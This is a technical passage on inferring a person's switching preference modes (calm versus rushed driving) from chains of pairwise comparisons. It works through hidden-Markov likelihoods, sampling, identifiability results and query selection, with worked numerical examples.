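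Rushed choices can still cluster under a uniform matrix if provocations come in runs or if rushed drivers pick options that provoke them further. But once the system knows the last trajectory, earlier answers give no further information about the present mode and help only in learning the weights. The model is then a static mixture whose proportions depend on something the system can observe. This removes much of the reason for a hidden state, which was to track moods whose causes the system can't observe.

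Basu and colleagues used this matrix with two modes in their implementation. To simplify the calculation, they had first restricted each row of G to zeros and one repeated value, so the designer decides only which switches are possible. With two modes, a row then has three possible forms before experience is taken into account: the user never leaves the mode, always leaves it, or is equally likely to stay or leave. None of these describes a driver who usually stays calm. The restriction is less severe with three or more modes. For example, a band matrix with rows such as (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½) satisfies it, and the current mode still affects the next one.

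The hierarchical queries also fit a uniform matrix better than a persistent one. Basu and colleagues assume that the next mode depends only on the current experience and use the context trajectory to reset the user's mode at the start of each query. With our original G, the reset would be incomplete. A rushed driver would still be rushed with probability 0.80 after watching a neutral clip and 0.47 after watching an open road.

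### What the other assumptions exclude

The model uses one set of given features to describe both what the user likes and what changes the user's mood. Basu designed these features by hand. Her feature for closeness to other cars is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two cars, so it has the same value whether the other car cut in or the driver crept up behind it. Because this feature alone can't distinguish the two cases, a designer who wanted the model to learn that only cut-ins annoy people would have to think of adding a feature for which car closed the gap. An upsetting phone call doesn't appear in the trajectory, so the model can only represent its effect as part of the natural switching in G.

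The designer also fixes the number of modes in advance. If the driver is sometimes tired, with a third set of preferences, a two-mode model has to account for the tired answers with the calm and rushed weights, which pulls those weights towards a compromise, much as in a static fit. Extra modes add more weights, though. With five features, a static reward has 5 weights. Two modes need 10 reward weights and 5 more for switching, because only the difference between the two modes' β affects the transitions. Three modes need 25 weights in total, and the designer has to fill in a larger G. A finite set of modes can also represent drift only as a series of small jumps.

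The mode can't change within a sub-query. The model therefore can't represent a driver who loses patience halfway through a ten-second clip, or a user who judges one option while calm and the other while annoyed. G also depends on the length of the clips. If the driver's matrix applies to ten-second clips, a calm driver with only neutral experiences will be rushed a minute later with probability 0.16, so a designer who moved to one-minute clips would need a new matrix.

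The last assumption is that the next mode depends only on the present mode and the last trajectory. However, the models that best fitted Holmes and colleagues' pooled scores used the previous two days. The model can still represent some build-up across repeated cut-ins. A driver who starts calm is rushed with probability 0.19 after one cut-in, 0.34 after two and 0.44 after three, because each cut-in is another chance to switch. But if the driver is still calm after two cut-ins, the third has the same 0.19 chance of causing a switch as the first.

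A designer could solve this by adding an "irritated" mode between calm and rushed, with the same reward weights as calm but a higher chance of switching to rushed. An irritated driver would choose like a calm one until the next provocation, so the learner could not use the driver's answers to tell the two modes apart until the driver switched.

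## How are modes and transitions inferred from a user's answers?

The learner must infer the driver's present mode and the weights w and β from the clips the driver watched and the options they picked. Both tasks require computing the probability of a sequence of answers under given weights. The choice of questions comes first, because the usual kind of comparison hides most of the evidence for switching.

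### Why the questions come in chains

Suppose a designer asks our driver the lorry question once a week. 26% of the answers are fast, and their order shows no pattern because any rushed spell will almost certainly have ended by the following week. Someone with no modes, who picks the fast option with probability 0.26 every time, would produce the same kind of record. The designer can tell the two people apart by asking the question twice in quick succession, because the driver who switches picks fast both times in 14.4% of pairs, and the other person in only 6.8%.

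Isolated comparisons also separate a provocation from its effect on the user, as in the merging-car example from Basu and colleagues. In a hierarchical query, each comparison continues from the clip before it, so the learner has a record of what the user watched just before each answer.

This adds some viewing time, because a query with two comparisons takes five clips, while two isolated comparisons take four and produce the same number of answers. Bıyık notes that a pairwise comparison gives at most one bit of information, so with ten-second clips the user watches for 50 seconds to give at most two bits. The designer also needs two versions of the second comparison, one for each possible first answer.

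### The probability of a chain of answers

If the learner knew the driver's mode at every step, the probability of the answers would be a simple product. It would multiply the probability of the starting mode, the probability of each move from one mode to the next, and the probability of each answer in the mode of that moment. Since the learner doesn't know the modes, it calculates this product for every possible sequence of modes and adds up the results:

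P(a₁, …, a_s | w, β) = Σ P(m₀) × Π_i [ P(m_{i−1} → m_i | ξ_{i−1}) × P(a_i | m_i) ].

Here s is the number of sub-queries, a_i is the answer to sub-query i, and m_i is the mode at that point. The sum runs over all sequences m₀, …, m_s, and the product runs over i = 1, …, s. ξ₀ is the context trajectory, and each later ξ_i is the option the user picked in sub-query i. The arrow term is the transition formula from the previous section.

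In one example, a neutral context is followed by two lorry questions, and G is the driver's original matrix. If the driver picks fast both times, there are eight sequences to add up.

| Mode during the context | At the first answer | At the second answer | Probability with both answers fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | Calm | 0.0072 |
| Calm | Calm | Rushed | 0.0034 |
| Calm | Rushed | Calm | 0.0007 |
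| Calm | Rushed | Rushed | 0.0259 |
| Rushed | Calm | Calm | 0.0004 |
| Rushed | Calm | Rushed | 0.0002 |
| Rushed | Rushed | Calm | 0.0029 |
| Rushed | Rushed | Rushed | 0.1037 |

The last row, for example, is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9. The total is 0.1444, the 14.4% from earlier. The case where the driver was rushed throughout makes up 72% of that total, and the case where the driver was calm throughout and slipped twice makes up only 5%.

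To combine several queries, the learner multiplies their likelihoods, computing each one from the stationary distribution. This assumes that the context trajectory resets the mode, but with our matrix it does so only partly. A driver who has just given two fast answers would still be rushed at the first comparison of the next query with probability 0.61, assuming neutral clips and no break. The model discards this information and resets the probability of being rushed to 0.20.

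### The forward recursion

With k modes and s sub-queries, there are k^(s+1) possible mode sequences, so three modes and ten sub-queries give 177,147. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Hybrid Models* (2021) has a similar sum over hidden sequences and describes it as intractable in most cases.

The sum can be much shorter because what happens next depends on the present mode and not on how the user got there. Sequences that have reached the same mode can therefore be merged. Let f_i(j) be the probability that the user gives the first i answers and is in mode j at sub-query i. The recursion starts from f₀(j) = P(m₀ = j), and each step is

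f_i(j) = P(a_i | j) × Σ_l f_{i−1}(l) × P(l → j | ξ_{i−1}).

Adding up f_s(j) over the modes gives the likelihood. Each step computes k numbers, each a sum of k terms, so the whole calculation involves about s × k² terms, or 90 for three modes and ten sub-queries.

For the two fast answers, a neutral context leaves the driver at 0.8 calm and 0.2 rushed. The first fast answer gives f₁(calm) = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and f₁(rushed) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The second gives

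f₂(calm) = (0.08 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.20) × 0.1 = 0.0112,

f₂(rushed) = (0.08 × 0.05 + 0.18 × 0.80) × 0.9 = 0.1332.

These add up to 0.1444, as in the table. With two modes and two sub-queries, the recursion and the full sum both have eight terms, so Basu and colleagues, who worked with queries of this size, did no extra work by writing out the sum in full. The recursion needs fewer terms than the full sum for longer chains, such as those a system would need to follow a driver through an hour of traffic.

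### From answers to a belief about the mode

Dividing each f_i(j) by their total gives the belief over modes, meaning the probability of each mode after the answers so far. After one fast answer, the belief that the driver is rushed rises from 0.20 to 0.18/0.26 = 0.69. The driver may calm down before the next choice, though, so the belief for that choice is

0.69 × 0.80 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.57.

The model then predicts another fast answer with probability 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.1 = 0.56 (figures calculated from unrounded values). The static fit predicts 0.26 after any history.

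| Answers so far, oldest first | Belief that the driver is rushed at the next choice | Predicted probability of a fast answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Fast | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Slow | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fast, fast | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Slow, fast | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Fast, slow | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Slow, slow | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A system that uses only the last answer would choose fast after a fast answer and slow after a slow one. This suits the driver's mode 84% of the time (0.26 × 0.57 + 0.74 × 0.93), compared with 80% for always choosing slow. A system that uses the last two answers would choose fast only if both were fast, because after a slow answer followed by a fast one, the probability that fast suits the driver's mode is only 0.35. This raises the figure to 87%. Using earlier answers as well adds less than half a percentage point.

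Even with the correct weights and transition matrix, inference from answers recovers only about 7 of the 20 points that perfect knowledge of the mode would gain, because the moods are too short. However many fast answers the driver gives in a row, the estimated probability that the driver will be rushed at the next choice never exceeds 0.78, because a rushed driver always has a 20% chance of calming down before then.

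Observed events also help infer the mode. If another car cuts in after that first fast answer, the belief for the next choice becomes 0.71 instead of 0.57. After a slow answer, the same event raises it from 0.07 to only 0.21.

### Learning the weights

In practice the learner doesn't know w and β. It applies Bayes' rule after each query, as for a static reward, but with the likelihood derived above:

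p(w, β | answers) ∝ P(answers | w, β) × p(w, β).

Bıyık starts from a uniform distribution over weights whose norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most 1. Under this limit, the rewards of the two lorry options, which differ by 1 on each of two features, could differ by at most √2 ≈ 1.41, so no user could prefer one of them with probability above 0.80. The limit would also exclude our calm driver, whose weights have a norm of 3.35. A designer can avoid the problem by rescaling the features or by using the coefficient that multiplies every reward in Bıyık's choice rule.

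Suppose there are only two candidates, the switching driver and a person without modes who picks fast 26% of the time, and the learner starts at even odds. Each query shows neutral contexts followed by two lorry questions. Two fast answers have probability 0.1444 under the switching driver and 0.0676 under the person without modes, so they favour the switching driver by about 2.1 to 1. Two slow answers favour the switching driver by only 1.14 to 1, and one of each favours the person without modes by 1.7 to 1. If the user really does switch, the log-odds move towards the truth by an average of 0.074 per query, so it takes about 40 queries, or 80 answers, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Eighty answers in one unbroken chain would supply roughly twice as much evidence, because every answer after the first would directly follow another.

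That was a choice between two fully specified candidates. The model that Basu and colleagues fitted to driving has 15 unknown weights, and even ten possible values for each would give 10¹⁵ combinations. The learner can't list that many candidates, so it has to sample them.

Sampling is easier for a static reward because its likelihood is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the likelihood never curves upwards as a function of the weights. This function has no separate peaks, so a search that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck on the wrong one. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) speeds up sampling further by replacing the static reward's answer probabilities with a simpler log-concave function.

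Basu and colleagues state that their likelihood is not log-concave. Our own explanation uses two modes and a uniform G. Exchanging the two modes' weights in both w and β only relabels the modes, so the likelihood stays the same. Averaging the original and exchanged weights gives both modes identical weights, which is just a static reward. If the likelihood were log-concave, this static reward would fit the answers at least as well as the two modes do. The likelihood is therefore not log-concave whenever the two modes fit better than that static reward.

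Basu and colleagues therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which can sample from a distribution of any shape. In its simplest form, it holds one set of weights at a time and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a random change to the current weights.
2. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed weights by that of the current ones. Only the ratio matters, so the learner never has to calculate the constant that makes the posterior add up to one.
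3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the proposed weights. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.

Over a long run, the algorithm visits each set of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. With the same two candidates as before, after one query with two fast answers, it always accepts a proposed move to the switching driver and accepts a move in the other direction with probability 0.0676/0.1444 = 0.47. It therefore spends 1/(1 + 0.47) = 68% of its time on the switching driver, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives directly.

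Early samples depend on the starting point, and consecutive samples resemble each other. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024), which samples a user's preference weights in the same way, discards an initial run of steps and then leaves a gap between the samples it keeps. It draws each proposal at random from the whole space. With 15 weights and a posterior concentrated in a small region, nearly all such proposals would be rejected. Proposals that change the current weights only slightly are accepted more often, but the algorithm may then take a very long time to cross the low-probability region between two peaks, and a short run can miss one of them.

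### Stopping the modes from swapping names

Exchanging the modes' names also causes a problem called label switching. If the prior treats mode 1 and mode 2 identically, every sample with the calm weights in mode 1 has an equally probable counterpart with them in mode 2. Averaging over all the samples would give both modes the same weights, so the learner would report a static user even after the answers had clearly separated two modes.

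To prevent this, Basu and colleagues require the first entry of β to be largest for mode 1, second largest for mode 2, and so on. In our example, the first entry is the weight on progress, which is 1.5 for the calm mode-utility and 0 for the rushed one, so calm is always mode 1.

The first feature has to be chosen with care, because the rule works less well when that feature has little to do with switching. If its true weight were the same in both modes, the data couldn't determine which mode comes first, and the samples would again mix the two ways of naming the modes. Under the identity matrix, where the user never switches, β has no effect on the answers, so the rule can't keep the two modes' reward weights separate. The designer would then have to order the modes by an entry of w.

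### What the tested version can infer

The version that Basu and colleagues tested has two modes, two sub-queries and a uniform G. They write its likelihood as a sum over the four possible pairs of modes at the two answers. It simplifies further. The uniform matrix removes the present mode from the transition formula, so every term in the sum is a part that depends only on the first mode multiplied by a part that depends only on the second. The sum is then a product of two separate sums:

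P(a₁, a₂ | w, β) = [Σ_j q_j(ξ₀) P(a₁ | j)] × [Σ_j q_j(ξ₁) P(a₂ | j)],

where q_j(ξ) = exp(U_j(ξ)) / Σ_m exp(U_m(ξ)) is the probability of mode j after trajectory ξ. (This factorisation is our own derivation. Basu and colleagues leave the likelihood as a sum over pairs.)

Once the weights are fixed, the first answer can affect the second only by determining which clip comes before the second comparison. Suppose the context shows a cut-in and both lorry options are neutral. With our original matrix, the driver picks fast in the second comparison with probability 0.63 after a fast first answer and 0.17 after a slow one. With the uniform matrix, the probability is 0.50 in both cases.

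A hierarchical query in this version therefore gives the learner the same kind of evidence as two separate questions, each with one clip followed by one comparison. Chaining them requires one fewer clip, since the option chosen in the first comparison serves as the context for the second. But the learner detects switching here from which clip preceded each answer, and separate questions would also provide that information.

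A model can drop the link between steps and still use the past. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network, which takes the record so far as input and outputs a probability for each mode. The posterior also splits into one factor per step, and the computation it requires grows linearly with the number of modes instead of quadratically. The uniform-G model has a similar form, but its mode probabilities depend only on the last trajectory rather than the full record.

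### Estimating the transition matrix from demonstrations

In Basu and colleagues' method, the designer supplies the matrix G. Researchers who study demonstrations (records of what a person or animal did) usually estimate the matrix from the data. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that an animal switches between several reward functions according to a Markov chain with a fixed, unknown transition matrix, Λ. They fit the rewards and Λ together by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden modes from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those modes. For a hidden Markov model, this is called the Baum–Welch algorithm.

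Each round begins with the forward recursion and a backward one. The backward recursion starts at the end of the record and computes, for each mode at each step, how probable the later actions are given that mode. Multiplying the two results and rescaling gives the probability of each mode at each step given the whole record. For example, after one fast answer from our driver, the probability that the driver was rushed during that answer is 0.69. If the next answer is slow, the probability that the driver was rushed during the first falls to 0.40.

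The new estimate of the matrix is then

Λ_ij = Σ_t P(m_{t−1} = i, m_t = j | record) / Σ_t P(m_{t−1} = i | record).

The numerator is the expected number of moves from mode i to mode j, and the denominator is the expected number of steps, excluding the last, that the animal spent in mode i. Because the modes are hidden, each pair of steps contributes fractions of a move. With our driver's current values, a fast answer followed by a slow one counts as 0.28 of a move from rushed to calm, 0.12 of a stay in rushed and 0.59 of a stay in calm. The algorithm re-estimates the starting probabilities similarly, and it refits each reward function to the steps that probably belong to its mode.

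*Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) describes the usual rule of stopping the algorithm once the likelihood improves by less than a set threshold from one round to the next. The likelihood never falls between rounds, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest one. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran each fit from 10 random starting points and kept the run that best predicted held-out data. They also began every run with a transition matrix whose diagonal entries were close to 0.95, so the search started from persistent modes.

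The update formula needs many observed steps in unbroken sequences. In one of Zhu and colleagues' data sets, nine mice each completed at least seven sessions of about 87 trials, which gives roughly 600 transitions per mouse. Over that many transitions, our driver would go from calm to rushed about 24 times and back about as often. Fifty hierarchical queries with two comparisons each contain only 50 transitions between answered choices. The driver would be rushed before about ten of these and would calm down in two of them. The learner would have to estimate the matrix's 0.20 probability of moving from rushed to calm from those two moves, without observing either directly.

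Even with hundreds of trials per mouse, Zhu and colleagues first fitted one model to all nine mice together, then used the result as the starting point for fitting each mouse. This also kept the modes' names consistent across mice, so they needed no ordering rule. A company with many users could do the same with answers to comparisons, provided that most users' modes last about equally long.

The closed formula for Λ works only because the matrix is the same at every step. In Basu and colleagues' model, the transition probabilities change with experience, so β has no such formula. Expectation-maximisation could still fit the model. By our own derivation, each round would consist of ordinary weighted logistic regressions, one for each mode's reward weights and one for the mode-utility weights. But it would give a single best estimate, and Basu and colleagues need a whole distribution to choose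 the next question.

A designer who wanted both could treat the entries of G as unknown and sample them along with the weights, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. With two modes, this adds only two numbers to infer. After 50 short queries, though, the answers would barely narrow them down, so the designer's initial guess would still largely determine the model's estimate of how long a mood lasts.

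## Can pairwise answers identify the modes at all?

Maya ranks three options A, B, C half of the time and C, B, A the other half. Tom is split evenly between A, C, B and B, C, A. Both always answer according to their current ranking. Suppose a designer asks them about one pair at a time, at moments so far apart that the order of the answers carries no information. Each of them then picks either option in every pair half the time. No number of these answers will let the designer tell Maya from Tom, or either of them from someone who tosses a coin.

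The difference matters to a system that serves them. If it doesn't know which mode Maya is in, B is a safe choice, because she never ranks it last. B is riskier for Tom, because half of the time he ranks it last.

Parameters are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them. For a user with modes, data can determine the parameters only up to renaming the modes and adding a constant to all of one mode's rewards. A better sampling algorithm can't make up for a lack of identifiability. For example, given Maya's isolated answers, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm would visit Maya's parameters and Tom's in proportions that depend only on the prior.

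### Counting what the answers supply

Most of the theory concerns static mixtures, where the order of the answers doesn't matter. Suppose our driver has one fast option and several slow ones, and the slow ones are equally good in both modes. Three numbers are unknown: the share of time the driver is rushed, and the probability of picking fast over slow in each mode. The driver picks fast over any slow option 26% of the time, and picks each of two slow options 50% of the time. A milder driver, who is in each mode half of the time and picks fast with probability 0.06 in one and 0.46 in the other, would produce the same percentages. Adding slow options doesn't help tell the two drivers apart, because every new comparison also gives 26% or 50% for both.

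Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, used cases like this, with one odd option among equals, to prove that pairwise answers alone cannot identify every user with two or more modes, no matter how many options there are.

Choices from larger sets do add information. Our driver picks the fast option from a set of one fast and two slow options 20.6% of the time, and the milder driver picks it 16.5% of the time. A choice from four options gives a third equation, so there are as many equations as unknowns. That count doesn't prove the modes can be identified, but it agrees with what Zhao and Xia proved: choices from two, three and four options together identify every user with two modes, provided there are at least four options in total, while choices from at most three don't identify every such user.

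If the designer knows that the two modes are equally common, choices from two and from three options are enough to identify them, as Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins proved in 2018. Their result covers Maya and Tom. When asked for the best of all three options, Maya never picks B and Tom never picks C. Tang's *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (2020) restates the theorem and extends it to modes that are not equally common. With only three options, some users with unequally common modes are not identifiable, but Tang shows that they are a negligible fraction of all possible users.

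The same counting works for full rankings. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which the user picks the best option by the softmax choice rule, then the best of the rest, and so on. If one option differs from m − 1 equal ones, the only information in a ranking is the position of the odd option, and the probabilities of its m positions give m − 1 independent numbers. A user with k modes has 2k − 1 unknowns (k strengths of preference and k − 1 free shares of time), so there must be at least 2k options. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that full rankings of fewer than 2k options cannot identify every user, and that four options are enough for two modes. They conjecture that 2k options are enough for any k.

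They apply the result to a well-known analysis of an Irish election, which sorted voters into four blocs from their rankings of five candidates. Identifying four blocs is guaranteed in every case only if there are at least eight candidates, so a quite different set of blocs might fit the same ballots equally well.

### Almost every user

These negative results show that some users are not identifiable. Generic identifiability is a weaker property that allows such exceptions if they have measure zero, so a user whose parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be one.

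By that standard, pairs do much better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that pairwise answers generically identify two Bradley–Terry modes over five or more options. Five is also the smallest number of options for which the pairwise choice rates outnumber the unknowns, with ten rates against nine unknowns (four reward differences in each mode and one share of time). The theorem shows that Basu and colleagues were too strong in claiming, citing the 2018 paper, that pairwise comparisons can only teach a single static reward.

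For full rankings of m ≥ 6 options, Zhao and colleagues proved generic identifiability for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! modes. This allows two modes with six options, six with eight, and 24 with ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since four options are enough for two modes.

| What the user answers | Modes | Number of options | Which users it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2 or more | Any | Not all |
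| Pairs | 2 | 5 or more | Almost all |
| Best of two and best of three, with modes known to be equally common | 2 | 3 or more | All |
| Best of two, three and four | 2 | 4 or more | All |
| Full rankings | k | 2k − 1 or fewer | Not all |
| Full rankings | 2 | 4 or more | All |
| Full rankings | Up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! | m, at least 6 | Almost all |

The "almost all" in the theorems leaves out some users whose modes can't be identified from pairwise answers. Suppose a user's two modes have exactly opposite rewards, and the user spends 55% of the time in one and 45% in the other. If the majority mode picks an option with probability x, the user picks it with probability 0.55x + 0.45(1 − x) = 0.45 + 0.1x. A user who follows the majority mode's rewards 10% of the time and answers at random otherwise picks it with the same probability, 0.1x + 0.9 × 0.5. These probabilities therefore can't distinguish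 a user with a second mode, which a system should track, from one who answers at random 90% of the time. Exact opposites are rare, but identifying the modes of a user close to one of these exceptions may take an enormous number of answers, and the theorems put no limit on that number.

### When rewards are weighted sums of features

In the theorems so far, every option has its own reward in each mode. If rewards are instead weighted sums of known features, the number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of options. With two modes and five features, there are 11 unknowns (ten weights and the share of time spent in one of the modes), and six trajectories already give 15 pairs.

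Known features also help with the odd option among equals, because they provide a new choice probability without a larger choice set. A fast option with twice the progress and twice the closeness to other cars has twice the reward difference. Our driver would pick this option over a slow one 20.7% of the time, and the milder driver 21.2%. That gap is enough to tell the two drivers apart in principle, but a designer who asked only this question would need about 40,000 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1. With an option four times as extreme, about 1,200 answers would be enough, though such an option may not be possible on a given road.

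The opposite-rewards exception remains even when rewards are linear. If one mode's weights are w and the other's are −w, the calculation above holds for every comparison, whatever the features.

### How order in time helps

Now suppose the designer asks about A and B, then quickly asks about B and C, and that Maya and Tom each keep their mode from one answer to the next with probability 0.9. Maya answers "A over B, then B over C" when she starts in her A, B, C mode and stays there, which happens 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. Tom gives those answers only if he switches from A, C, B to B, C, A, which happens 5% of the time. Every pair of answers favours one of them by 9 to 1. If each answer's mode were instead drawn independently, every pair would have a probability of 25% for both users, so the answers could not distinguish Maya from Tom.

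Two consecutive answers aren't always enough to identify the modes. Our driver picks fast 26% of the time, and twice in a row 14.4% of the time. A driver who switches modes more often could produce the same two figures. This second driver is rushed 30% of the time instead of 20%, in spells that average 3.3 choices instead of 5, and picks fast with probability 0.02 when calm and 0.82 when rushed. A third answer distinguishes the two drivers, because the first and third answers are both fast 12.5% of the time for our driver and 11.1% for the other.

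For two modes, a fixed transition matrix and one question asked three times in a row, the parameters can even be worked out by hand. Count fast as 1 and slow as 0, and subtract the average, 0.26, from every answer. Let c₁ be the average product of two neighbouring results, c₂ that of the first and third, and t that of all three. Write p for the share of time the driver is rushed, Δ for the difference between the two modes' probabilities of picking fast, and λ for one minus the two switching probabilities. Then

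c₁ = p(1 − p)Δ²λ, c₂ = p(1 − p)Δ²λ², t = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)Δ³λ².

For our driver, c₁ = 0.0768, c₂ = 0.0576 and t = 0.0276. The steps are:

1. λ = c₂/c₁ = 0.75, so the two switching probabilities add up to 0.25.
2. (1 − 2p)Δ = t/c₂ = 0.48, and p(1 − p)Δ² = c₁/λ = 0.1024.
3. Δ² = 0.48² + 4 × 0.1024 = 0.64, so Δ = 0.8 and p = 0.2.

Together with the average of 0.26, these give the driver's answer probabilities in the two modes, 0.1 and 0.9, and the switching probabilities, 0.05 and 0.20. Taking Δ = −0.8 only swaps the modes' names. The method fails if the answer probabilities are the same in both modes, if the driver never enters one of the modes, or if λ is zero, meaning the next mode doesn't depend on the present one.

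In a hidden Markov model, 2k − 1 consecutive answers to one two-way question are generically enough to identify k modes, so three answers suffice for two modes and five for three. This follows from a theorem Kruskal proved in 1977, which Allman, Rhodes and Matias (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, advocated using for models with hidden variables. The theorem gives conditions under which a three-way table splits into a sum of simple parts in only one way. It applies here because, once the middle mode of the chain is known, the answers before it, the answer at that point and the answers after it are independent of one another. The table of their joint probabilities is therefore such a sum, with one part for each mode. Having 2k − 1 answers is again a sufficient condition, and a chain that mixes several questions may need fewer.

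### The 2019 design

Basu and colleagues tested chains of two answers, one fewer than that condition requires. But a longer chain would not have helped, because they also used a uniform G, which removes persistence (λ = 0).

What remains is the effect of the clips. After a given clip, the driver picks fast with probability

P(fast) = e_calm + (e_rushed − e_calm) × q,

where e_calm and e_rushed are the two modes' probabilities of picking fast, and q is the probability that the clip leaves the driver rushed. With the uniform matrix and the mode-utilities from earlier, our driver picks fast 25% of the time after an open road, 50% after a neutral clip and 75% after a cut-in. A static reward that ignored the clips couldn't reproduce this, so there is evidence of something changing.

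These three figures are not enough to identify the modes. A driver with milder preferences, who picks fast with probability 0.2 when calm and 0.8 when rushed instead of 0.1 and 0.9, would give the same figures if the mode-utility weights were 2.49 instead of 1.5. The designer would need a more extreme clip to tell the two drivers apart. After a clip with twice the closeness of a cut-in, our driver picks fast 86% of the time and the other driver 80%. As the provocation grows, the probability of picking fast levels off at its value in the rushed mode, and at the other extreme it levels off at its value in the calm mode.

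This suggests that the design can identify two modes if the clips vary widely enough and influence the user, though this is our own argument and not a proof. In driving, each comparison has to start where the last clip ended, so a designer can't put every clip before every comparison, but shared feature weights let similar comparisons substitute for one another. If the clips have no influence, the model reduces to isolated pairwise answers from two equally common modes. Maya's moods don't depend on what she has just watched, so even if she answered in long chains, this version of the model would treat her answers as coin tosses.

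Basu and colleagues show in simulations that the learner can recover two modes. They describe modelling the transitions as a way of relaxing the problem. They don't prove identifiability or offer any other theoretical guarantee for the case they tested, and they leave guarantees for more modes and longer chains to further research.

### Asking for rankings

In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), Myers, Bıyık and colleagues kept the static mixture but asked users to rank several trajectories at once. One ranking is enough to tell Maya from Tom, because all the comparisons in it come from the same mode.

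Myers and colleagues estimate each mode's feature weights and share of the data by Bayesian updating and Metropolis–Hastings sampling. They rely on Zhao and colleagues' factorial bound for identifiability. That bound assumed that every answer ranks all the available options, which would leave a system no choice of questions. Myers and colleagues extended it to rankings of K trajectories taken from a larger collection. They used K = 6, which satisfies the bound for two modes and also makes each answer more informative. Zhao and Xia's result for rankings of four options at a time suggests that identification alone would need fewer than six options per ranking.

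In the first experiment, Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of experts with different rewards, who together ranked trajectories from LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. Over 15 rankings, the error of a model with two rewards fell steadily. The median error of a single-reward model stayed roughly constant, and its mean error grew erratically, mostly because of pairs whose rewards were far apart. The simulated experts followed the two-reward model exactly, so the result shows that a single-reward model fails on such data, but it doesn't show how common such data are.

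Myers and colleagues then ran two user studies. In LunarLander, 24 people ranked trajectories under one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The instruction was picked at random for each ranking, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and was not given to the learner. In the other study, 13 pairs of people ranked clips of a robot putting a banana on a shelf, and the learner was not given the identity of the person who had answered. The researchers scored the learned models by how well they predicted ten further rankings. In LunarLander, models trained on sets chosen to be most informative needed nine or ten rankings to reach the score that models trained on randomly chosen sets reached after 15, or about 35% fewer rankings. In the robot study, they needed about 10% fewer.

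These studies show that people can supply usable rankings of six clips, and that the choice of clips matters. They provide less evidence about moods, because the experimenters created the modes, either by instruction or by mixing two people's answers. They also drew the mode afresh for each ranking, so modes didn't persist between rankings. The studies didn't compare rankings with chains of comparisons.

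A ranking can give more information per second of viewing than a hierarchical query, but it requires more work from the user. Six clips have 720 possible orders, so ranking them can give up to 9.5 bits. With ten-second clips, that takes a minute of viewing, compared with 50 seconds for the two bits from a hierarchical query. But sorting six clips can take ten pairwise comparisons, and Myers and colleagues warn that rankings may take too long when there are many modes.

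Learning from rankings also requires the user to stay in one mode while making each ranking. Suppose a user ranks six clips by picking the best, then the best of the remaining five, and so on, and each pick takes as long as one of our driver's choices. The five picks leave four chances to switch modes. A calm driver would stay calm through all five picks 81% of the time, but a rushed driver would stay rushed only 41% of the time. Many rankings that start in the rushed mode would therefore mix the two modes, and the model would treat each one as coming from a single mode.

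The larger limitation for our purposes is that the ranking model has no transitions. It can learn what a driver wants in each mode and how common each mode is, but it can't use the last answer to predict the next mode. A designer could combine the two methods by first learning the rewards from rankings. The driver's answer probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are then known, and pairs of consecutive answers are enough to find the switching probabilities. The 26% of fast answers gives the share of time spent rushed, and the 14.4% of pairs with two fast answers gives the persistence.

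## Which questions should the system ask?

Suppose the learner already knows that a calm driver picks the fast option with probability 0.1. It doesn't know whether a rushed driver picks it with probability 0.9, as ours does, or is undecided and picks it half the time. If our driver were always rushed when the lorry question came up, about 8 answers would settle this at odds of 20 to 1. If the question came up at random moments, with the driver rushed only 20% of the time, it would take about 150 answers, because most of them would come from a calm driver, whose probability the learner already knows.

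When preferences switch between modes, the system chooses the question, but the user's current mode determines which weights the answer is about. A static reward avoids this problem because every answer is about the same set of weights. The driving model also has three times as many weights to learn as a static reward.

Jha, Ashwood and Pillow (2022), in *Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, worked out how hidden modes affect the choice of questions in a simpler model, where each response is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise. With one set of weights, adapting the inputs to earlier responses gains nothing. If there are K sets, each in force equally often, an input whose response reveals which set is in force can carry K times as much Fisher information (a measure of how precisely a response determines the weights) as one whose response doesn't.

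### Volume removal

Basu and colleagues choose questions by volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues had used for static rewards. The learner's belief over (w, β) has a total probability of one. When the user gives the answer pair a = (a₁, a₂) to a hierarchical query q, the Bayesian update, before rescaling, reduces that total to

P̄(a) = E[P(a | w, β, q)],

the probability of those answers averaged over the belief. The answers have therefore removed 1 − P̄(a). The learner expects each answer pair with probability P̄(a), so the expected volume removed is

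Σ_a P̄(a) × (1 − P̄(a)) = 1 − Σ_a P̄(a)².

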